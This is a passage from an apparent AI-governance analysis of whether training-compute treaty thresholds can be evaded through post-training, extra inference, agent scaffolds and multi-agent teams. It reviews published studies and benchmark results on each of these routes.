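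If developers split training compute equally between pretraining and post-training, a pretraining-only limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training in total, a small difference compared with the thousandfold range of the published thresholds. If all FLOP were equally useful, negotiators could correct for this by halving the limit. Halving it would not be enough if some post-training compute adds far more capability than the same amount of pretraining compute.

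### What the first few per cent buys

Post-training seems to have added far more to early reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla reports that they had a compute-equivalent gain of about ten on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on two mathematics tests, MATH and Mock AIME. A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement without the change that produced it. On those tests, a reasoning model trained with 10^24 FLOP would do about as well as an ordinary model trained with 10^25.

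If the tenfold gain took about as much compute as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, developers achieved it with roughly 4% more compute. Counting that 4% would barely change the total, so negotiators would have to cut the threshold by a factor of ten to offset the gain.

The estimate probably doesn't apply to everything a model can do. All three tests have answers that are easy to check, like the tasks developers use for reinforcement learning. The gain could be much smaller for work that software can't grade. The estimate also includes the effect of longer reasoning at inference, so post-training accounts for only part of it.

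Pretraining methods can improve by a similar amount. Based on a trend fitted to small models, Meta says that its new pretraining recipe reaches the same capabilities as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Counting post-training compute toward a limit would not capture gains of this kind.

### Returns to larger runs

The early gains don't show what a much larger reinforcement learning run would add. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of GB200 chip time to study this, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training and fitted an S-shaped curve:

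R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the final method, which means that a run using twice M achieves 80% of the possible gain and one using four times M achieves 94%, leaving little for further compute to add. In a test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run closely predicted the scores when the run continued to 100,000 hours.

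But such a ceiling applies only to a particular model, problem set and training method. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using higher-precision arithmetic in the model's final layer. (Repeat runs of their final method differed by about 0.02.) Allowing rollouts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A treaty therefore couldn't rely on gains from reinforcement learning always levelling off at the same point.

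Some runs show no clear ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and compared the S-shaped curve with a log-linear one, on which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while one also trained on coding problems began to level off. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. Meta also reports log-linear gains on Muse Spark's training tasks and steady improvement on tasks outside the training set, though its source is a product announcement.

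Log-linear growth still requires rapidly increasing compute, because each equal gain takes ten times as much as the last. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord expects this scaling to become impractical soon. Using OpenAI's results, he estimates that reinforcement learning compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Developers could manage such increases at first because they started with so little reinforcement learning compute. But if it began at 1% of pretraining compute, a 10,000-fold increase would take it to 100 times pretraining compute.

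*How well does RL scale*, a web version of the essay, extends the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, which Ord considers equivalent to a 1,000-fold (10³) increase in inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs about twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so Ord's educated guess is that matching one of those steps would take a millionfold (10⁶) increase in reinforcement learning compute.

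Ord thinks reinforcement learning is inefficient because it provides so little information per FLOP. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, but in reinforcement learning it may get only one right-or-wrong result after a long attempt. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, which Ord wrote for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers tasks that take more than a million tokens to attempt. A right-or-wrong result carries at most one bit of information, so the model learns less than one bit per million tokens. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning on such tasks provides about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

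The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds that most attempts provide less than one bit, because a predictable result carries little information. By the standard formula, the average result provides a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely, and about 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 1% of the time.

Reinforcement learning provides less information per FLOP than pretraining. This helps explain why it needs so much compute, but doesn't establish that reinforcement learning's returns must diminish faster. If it always provided a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic scale would shift right without flattening. The curve would flatten only if the disadvantage grew during training. Ord expects the disadvantage to grow as developers train models on longer and more independent tasks. However, some bits are more useful than others.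 Learning whether a long proof is correct may improve a model's reasoning more than learning which of two similar words came next on a web page.

Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, accepts that extra inference is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve that way. But it calls the data on reinforcement learning limited and argues that methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Ord says Grok 4's performance didn't improve much despite its enormous post-training run, which would support his view, but he calls this evidence inconclusive.

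If Ord is right about diminishing returns, MIRI's limit on post-training would stop the largest runs, which add the least capability per FLOP, while allowing smaller, more efficient ones. A developer that pretrained a model with just under 10^24 FLOP and spent the same proportion on reinforcement learning as R1-Zero would use about 3.75 × 10^22 FLOP for that step. This would require the inspectors' approval but is well below the 10^23 FLOP at which MIRI would ban post-training. The limit would have to be much lower to prevent the large early gains.

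### Does reinforcement learning need a strong pretrained model?

If reinforcement learning could make any base model highly capable, a pretraining limit would achieve little. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the base model matters by training small models to play chess, where software can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of possible lines of play and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

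Models with lower prediction error after pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation rose from 0.93 with the least reinforcement learning compute to 0.99 with the most, so extra compute did not remove the advantage of a better base model. Models that had seen more pretraining data also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text.

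Consistent with this, Khatri and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, overtook their 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A limit that kept base models small and briefly trained would therefore also reduce what developers could gain from post-training.

But the chess experiments also suggest that a pretraining-only limit would miss a larger share of compute as budgets grow. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) instead finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that the best share rises at first and then falls, and that pretraining always receives the most compute. Neither result settles how a frontier developer should divide its compute. The chess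 study used at most about 10^20 FLOP per stage, ten thousand times less than the threshold in MIRI's ban.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often test this by counting a problem as solved if any of N attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@N. A base model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise the success rate on a single attempt without enabling the model to solve any problem that the base model could never solve.

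Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, both rates rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024. Across 240 questions, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Some of those strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than new, since 16 responses is a small sample.

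The chess models had similarly mixed results. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted a correct move that initially had a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

Greater reliability can matter as much for a safety limit as a new ability. A success rate of one in a thousand is useful when software can easily pick out the right answer, because the user can keep trying. In a long task with no such check, an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. A model that gets each step right on the first attempt can do work that its base model could not, even if the base model had some chance of getting every step right.

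The SemiAnalysis claim about GPT-4o is the strongest evidence that developers can improve capability substantially without a new base model. If it is correct, a treaty that froze pretraining after GPT-4o would have allowed OpenAI to develop o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. But GPT-4o was already a strong model, so its successors don't show what reinforcement learning could achieve with a base model trained under a low cap. A pretraining-only limit would still restrict capability if it were set well below today's largest models, but would leave room for large gains if it were set near them.

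Future training methods may make it harder to say where pretraining ends. Developers often follow general pretraining with midtraining, which uses a smaller selection of higher-quality text. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes experiments that mixed this text into the reinforcement learning updates instead of using it in a separate stage. At almost every compute budget, the mixed method did better on tests of generalisation than separate stages given the same total compute, though separate stages sometimes did better on tasks like those in training. A limit on all training could simply count the run's total compute. A pretraining-only limit, or a separate limit on post-training, would need a rule for dividing that compute between pretraining and post-training.

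## How far can inference compute replace training compute?

Even a strict limit on all training would still let people use more compute each time they run a finished model. That extra inference compute can make up for some of the training compute the limit rules out. How much it can make up for depends heavily on the task, and on many tasks the gains eventually stop.

### Ways to spend more on an answer

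The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer, so it can find mistakes and try other approaches. Agents that use tools can work for millions of tokens. That is more text than a model can take in at once, so the software around the model periodically replaces older material with a summary.

A user can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best answer. More attempts can turn up a rare success, but the user still has to find it, which is easy for code that has to pass a set of tests and hard for an essay or a medical opinion. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much checking matters on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. Letting models submit answers repeatedly raised scores by 25.2 percentage points over the first submission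 when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. Even the lower figure overstates what a user would gain, because it counts a question as solved if any submission was right, and a user who doesn't know the answer couldn't tell which submission that was.

Search uses the extra computation more selectively. In Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing systems, software follows possible sequences of moves, uses the model to estimate how promising each position is, and explores the better branches further. Ord gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, whose final network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it on the Elo scale of playing strength. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. Go suits search unusually well because it has fixed rules and a definite winner.

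### Ord's argument about deployed models

Ord's concern is that a developer could stay below a training threshold and make up the difference at deployment. His February 2025 essay suggests a rule of thumb for comparing a model that uses extra inference with one that relies on pretraining alone:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

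For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference, this gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord's example gives 10^27. A model trained at the lowest ban threshold in the published treaty drafts would then perform about as well as one trained at the highest.

Inference also lets users choose which tasks get more compute. More pretraining increases the compute needed for everything a developer does with the model, but a user can give one hard problem 100,000 times the usual amount. Ord therefore expects the first threat to come from people who care about a small number of tasks. Someone looking for help with a chemical or biological weapon, for example, would have more models to choose from.

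Ord's argument depends on the gains continuing over such large increases in inference compute. He acknowledges that current techniques often stop helping after a few orders of magnitude, and that getting further takes substantial research. As a sign of rapid progress, he points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on a set of reasoning puzzles. But these are different models, and OpenAI had greatly increased its reinforcement learning compute before o3, so the comparison doesn't show that o1-mini, or any other single model, could have made good use of 10,000 times its normal inference compute.

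*The Inference Gap*, a conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, cites DeepSeek-R1 as an existing case of inference compute replacing training compute. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, and it matched the reported performance of o1. This is weak evidence for the trade-off because OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute, and o1 also reasons at length. Their similar performance could equally show that DeepSeek trained its model more efficiently. R1 would have been illegal under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

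### Estimates of the exchange rate

Ord based his rule of thumb partly on *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023). The paper studied several techniques, including repeated sampling and search, and estimated how much extra inference a developer would need to match a model trained with more compute. Its estimates are relative to models such as GPT-4.

| Kind of task | Increase in inference per answer | Saving in training compute |
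|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need particular facts or very specific skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve reasoning in sequence or divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check and many attempts in parallel | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Villalobos and Atkinson had found the last of these only in programming and formal mathematics. They used results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that generates many programs for each problem. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs, about 28 times more inference compute replaced ten times more training compute. Further sampling eventually stopped helping because the filter that chose the submissions couldn't reliably pick out the best programs. The much larger trade-off requires checking every program, and Villalobos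 and Atkinson have low confidence in it because they extended their curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier mathematics test, the gains from more samples did run out.

The amount of inference compute needed to replace training compute can also change as a model improves. In the board game Hex, weak players needed about 40 times more search to replace a tenfold increase in training, while strong players needed about 13 times more search to replace a 40-fold increase. Near perfect play, the trade-off disappeared. Combining techniques doesn't usually multiply their benefits, since many of them work in similar ways. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to reduce training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, unless answers were easy to check. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* also treats the trade-off as limited, often to a few orders of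 magnitude.

These estimates predate reasoning models, which get some of the gain from extra inference compute in every answer. A developer therefore can't get the full gain again from a model that already writes thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Ruiloba Portilla's test on newer models

Ruiloba Portilla checked the trade-off against public test results up to 2026, matching scores and token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. His main analysis covers four benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a subset of the GPQA science questions), the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. He sorted the runs into eight bands by token count and into groups of varying width by training compute, then averaged the ten best scores in each combination.

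Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off, for models from every half-year examined. At the same number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher, as did newer models. On most benchmarks, the best score also came at a larger token count for newer models than for older ones. The rate of improvement per token showed no consistent trend.

His plateaus are less conclusive than they look, because the runs with the most tokens often come from different models than the runs with fewer. A verbose model can use many tokens and still score badly, which is little evidence of how the best model would perform with a larger token budget.

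Ruiloba Portilla estimated the exchange rate by comparing how many tokens models needed to score 0.70 on GPQA-Diamond. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for a run of the benchmark, and those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but these token counts differ by a factor of only about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both factors are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range for a tenfold saving in training compute.

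Token counts also overstate the inference compute needed to replace training compute, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If developers increase parameters and training data in equal proportion, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. Generating 14 times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much inference compute.

The correction varies between pairs of models. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, but the larger model has 5.1 billion active parameters and the smaller one 3.6 billion, so generating each token takes only about 1.4 times as much compute on the larger model.

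Ruiloba Portilla used this pair to compare how much models of different sizes improve when they use more tokens. OpenAI released both models on the same day, and users can set each to low or high reasoning effort. For each model and benchmark, he divided the increase in score between the two settings by the increase in the logarithm of the number of tokens. The larger model scored higher throughout. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use in customer service, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder benchmarks, but he calculated each model's rate of gain from only two points, so chance could have affected the ratios between the models considerably.

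The post concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder and longer tasks, but the gpt-oss results suggest the opposite. If the smaller model gains less from each extra token on hard tasks, its users will find it harder to match the larger model by using more tokens.

The study has other limits. It has few runs for each combination of training compute, token count and release date. Developers don't disclose the training compute of most closed models, and errors in outside estimates could change the exchange rate it finds. The benchmarks mostly cover science, mathematics and other questions with checkable answers. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling with selection, which produced Villalobos and Atkinson's largest trade-offs.

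Ruiloba Portilla argues that training thresholds are still viable because top performance requires both training and inference. Like Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds, this argument supports using them as an initial filter more than as a ban. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP were dangerous in ordinary use, a 10^24 FLOP model that matched it by using more inference would be dangerous too, even if more inference could also improve the larger model.

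### Results on long and difficult tasks

The benchmarks in that study mostly consist of separate questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested much longer tasks, mainly in hacking, where a program can confirm whether an attack succeeded. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

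Later models gained more from larger token budgets. AISI estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the most capable models when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI had previously found that, with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, the length doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would have taken about 13 months of new models.

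Some of this inference is simply the work that a long task requires. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The relationship held even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. A small token budget can therefore stop a capable model before it finishes, and raising the budget then reveals an ability the model already had from training.

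A weaker model may not benefit from more inference compute in the same way. AISI compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. But at 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Even a 59% gain would have brought GPT-4o to only 2.7 steps.

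McFadyen and colleagues, who work mostly at AISI, found further signs that older models make less use of large budgets. On the same simulated attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving within the 100 million tokens allowed, apparently because the later steps were beyond it. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the two oldest of the six models also levelled off earlier than most newer ones. The average gains varied widely between benchmarks:

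| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

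The gains in software are small partly because testers already use large token budgets. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Extra inference failed more clearly on HealthBench, where 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. These results come from one fairly simple setup, and better software around the model might produce larger gains.

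AISI compares older and newer models, which differ in training methods as well as compute, so its comparisons don't provide an exchange rate between training and inference compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers some evidence on model size. It tested agents with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on an Elo scale. Its baseline was making independent attempts and keeping the best one, which gains 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in tokens. This is because the best of 110 equally promising attempts is ten times as likely to be in a group of 100 as in a group of 10, and odds of ten to one correspond to 400 points. The agents kept improving as their budgets grew, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then shrank. Four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model produced curves of the same general shape.

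Mathematical proof should be one of the best cases for extra inference, because software can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify the result. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. Four other recent models solved none.

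Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent setup. Total spending rose from about $20,000 to more than $220,000, and the number of problems solved at least once rose from two to five. The successful attempts on the three additional problems each cost between $363 and $1,384, above the original $300 limit, so repeating the original test might not have solved them. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. Including failed attempts, each additional solved problem cost roughly $67,000.

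The need to write proofs in Lean may make Astra look weaker than it is. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalising it. AI could also solve many of the remaining problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. OpenAI used an unreleased model, so we can't infer from this whether Astra could have found the same proofs with more inference.

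### The price of raising a model above the limit

Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which is just within a 10^24 FLOP limit, normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer. The table shows how long one H100 chip would take to produce an answer with more inference, assuming it runs at 10% of its peak speed. The last column gives the training compute that the extra inference might replace.

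| Increase in inference | Tokens | Inference compute | Time on one H100 | Possible equivalent in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 6 × 10^13 FLOP | 0.6 seconds | None |
| 100 times | 100,000 | 6 × 10^15 FLOP | 1 minute | 10 to 100 times, depending on the task (Villalobos and Atkinson) |
| 10,000 times | 10 million | 6 × 10^17 FLOP | 100 minutes | About 600 times, if there is no plateau first (Ord's rule) |
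| 1,000,000 times | 1 billion | 6 × 10^19 FLOP | 7 days | 1,000 to 10,000 times, if answers are cheap to check (Villalobos and Atkinson) |

Someone with only a few important problems to solve can afford even the largest increase in inference compute. The main obstacle is whether the model can use it. On most language tasks, extra inference compute could probably raise a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to the level of one trained with about 10^25 FLOP, or perhaps 10^26 FLOP where the work divides into steps. Larger gains are plausible for programming, formal proofs and some kinds of hacking, but those estimates rest on uncertain extrapolation. A long attack on a network also requires steps that a weak model may never manage. Designing a pathogen would probably benefit less from repeated attempts, because checking each design takes laboratory work.

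A public service would need the extra inference compute for every answer. In the GPQA-Diamond comparison, the smaller model needs about 4.5 times as much inference compute to reach the same score. If it has 30 billion parameters, the training compute saved would cover about 120 million runs through the benchmark. A small group would never use that much, but a popular chatbot could, so a training limit would restrict large companies more than people with a few specialised uses.

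These prices are also likely to fall. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Epoch AI, replying to Ord, also argued that the burden of inference costs might not last. Some of the decline comes from training better small models, which a treaty could slow, but cheaper chips and more efficient software would still let people run existing models for longer at the same price.

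A treaty that restricts only training would therefore need a safety margin. If negotiators thought models became dangerous at 10^26 FLOP of training compute in ordinary use, they would have to set the limit between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to allow for the trade-off on most tasks, and lower still for tasks where software can check the answers.

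## How much do tools, scaffolds and teams of agents add?

A safety margin in a training limit would also have to allow for improvements in the software around a model. This software, called a scaffold or harness, lets a model that only produces text act on a computer. A better scaffold can raise a model's scores without changing its weights, sometimes while using less inference.

### One agent run

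*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines a scaffold by its control over what the model sees, how the software executes the model's actions and when the run ends.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. The scaffold sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line and a file editor. The model writes a short plan and outputs a command to run the program's tests. The scaffold runs the command and adds the results to the conversation, and the model uses them to choose its next action. If a command fails, the scaffold returns the error message so the model can try again. When the conversation gets too long, the scaffold deletes or summarises the oldest part, though the model can keep notes in a file. For a larger job, the scaffold can start a second copy of the model, give it part of the work and return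 only the result to the first copy. The run ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on time or steps.

Creating a scaffold takes almost no compute. Even if the 30-billion-parameter example model wrote one itself and used ten million tokens on drafts and tests, that would take 6 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of its pretraining compute.

A scaffold sends the model far more tokens than the final conversation contains, because it resends the whole conversation at each step. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation ends at 200,000 tokens, but the scaffold will have sent about 10 million in total. Services can avoid most of the repeated work by storing earlier calculations in a cache, though how much they avoid depends on the scaffold. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding the Right Fit* that one scaffold drew 94–99% of its input tokens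 from the cache, while others drew 49–77%.

### The first estimates, from 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first systematic estimate of how much tools, prompts, scaffolds and some kinds of fine-tuning improve AI models. They used other researchers' published results to calculate each improvement's compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match it. Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20. Any fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute.

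Tools produced some of the gains that required the least compute. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times more training compute. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of Toolformer's pretraining compute and did not increase inference compute.

An agent scaffold called LATS let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a set of short programming problems. LATS explored partial solutions to a depth of eight steps, with five options at each step and two model calls per option, so it used about 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 times as much inference. Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 10. A tenfold gain from 80 times as much inference is within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for most language tasks, so LATS may just have been a good way to use extra inference.

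These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models tested were much weaker than today's and developers have since trained models to use tools and reason at length. Davidson and colleagues also warned that their measure doesn't work for many agents. A model without a scaffold can't browse the web or run code, so no amount of extra training compute would match the gain.

### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

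A much larger difference appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how far the agent gets and how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two scaffolds. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

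| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The Provider Adapter scored much higher than the Standard scaffold at every setting and cost less. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it beat Standard's best result by 34 points. Across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that both scaffolds solved, it used 49% fewer tokens.

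According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness score compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison of Astra (99.9%) with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%) used scores from different scaffolds.

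The Standard harness probably lowered Astra's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available. When it kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

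The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore seems to show mostly how much a poorly matched scaffold can lower a model's score. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, so ordinary users had the stronger version. A regulator who tested the model only in a generic scaffold would have badly underestimated its abilities.

### Changing the scaffold on other tasks

Well-made scaffolds usually differ much less. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding scaffolds and repeated many runs unchanged to measure chance variation. On 45 hard bug-fixing tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. The exceptions depended on the model. A scaffold called OpenCode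 trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model but beat one of them by 14 points with another.

Li and colleagues found larger effects on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 57% in a scaffold called OpenHands and 30% in one called PI, while Astra scored 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. They didn't repeat runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but Claude's 27-point gap over 63 tasks probably isn't. One mundane cause was that PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs stalled on a command that never finished. Astra usually set its own time limits.

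Higher spending and extra features didn't reliably help. Astra scored 60% in PI at a cost of $4.66 per task, while another scaffold scored 52% at $19.94 per task. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2% of a set of bug-fixing tasks in SWE-agent but 38.8% in Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure instead of letting the model choose each step.

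A good scaffold can make up for a weaker model on some tasks, but not on the hardest ones. In Li and colleagues' tests of general terminal use, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 63% in its best scaffold, while Claude Opus 5 scored 58% in its worst. But on Terminal-Bench 4, which had the hardest tasks, DeepSeek scored below 10% in all four scaffolds, while Claude never fell below 30%.

### Single agents against teams

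Agents in a team can divide up a job, check each other's work or debate an answer. They also use more inference than one agent working alone, so a fair comparison gives the single agent the same compute. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, provides a formula for how many independent answers one agent could produce with the tokens used in a debate:

answers = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

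Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds and r is the fraction of an ordinary answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If r is one half, a two-round debate between five agents uses as many tokens as 20 independent answers.

Many studies compare a team with only one answer from a single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which the team beat a single answer and a fairer baseline was also available. In 53 of these, the team's advantage disappeared when the single agent could produce several answers and choose among them, for example by a vote. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, while a debate between five agents was right 71.5% of the time and a simple vote among five answers was right 74.7% of the time.

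Other controlled tests have had similar results. Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions with several linked steps when both had the same budget of reasoning tokens. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the compute of a single agent only matched its score of 0.739.

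Teams of agents help more when the work divides into separate parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with matched compute. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher, in relative terms, than a single agent. On a planning game where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of tasks. That threshold is a rough guide, because the paper's statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results.

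### A software project with 64 agents

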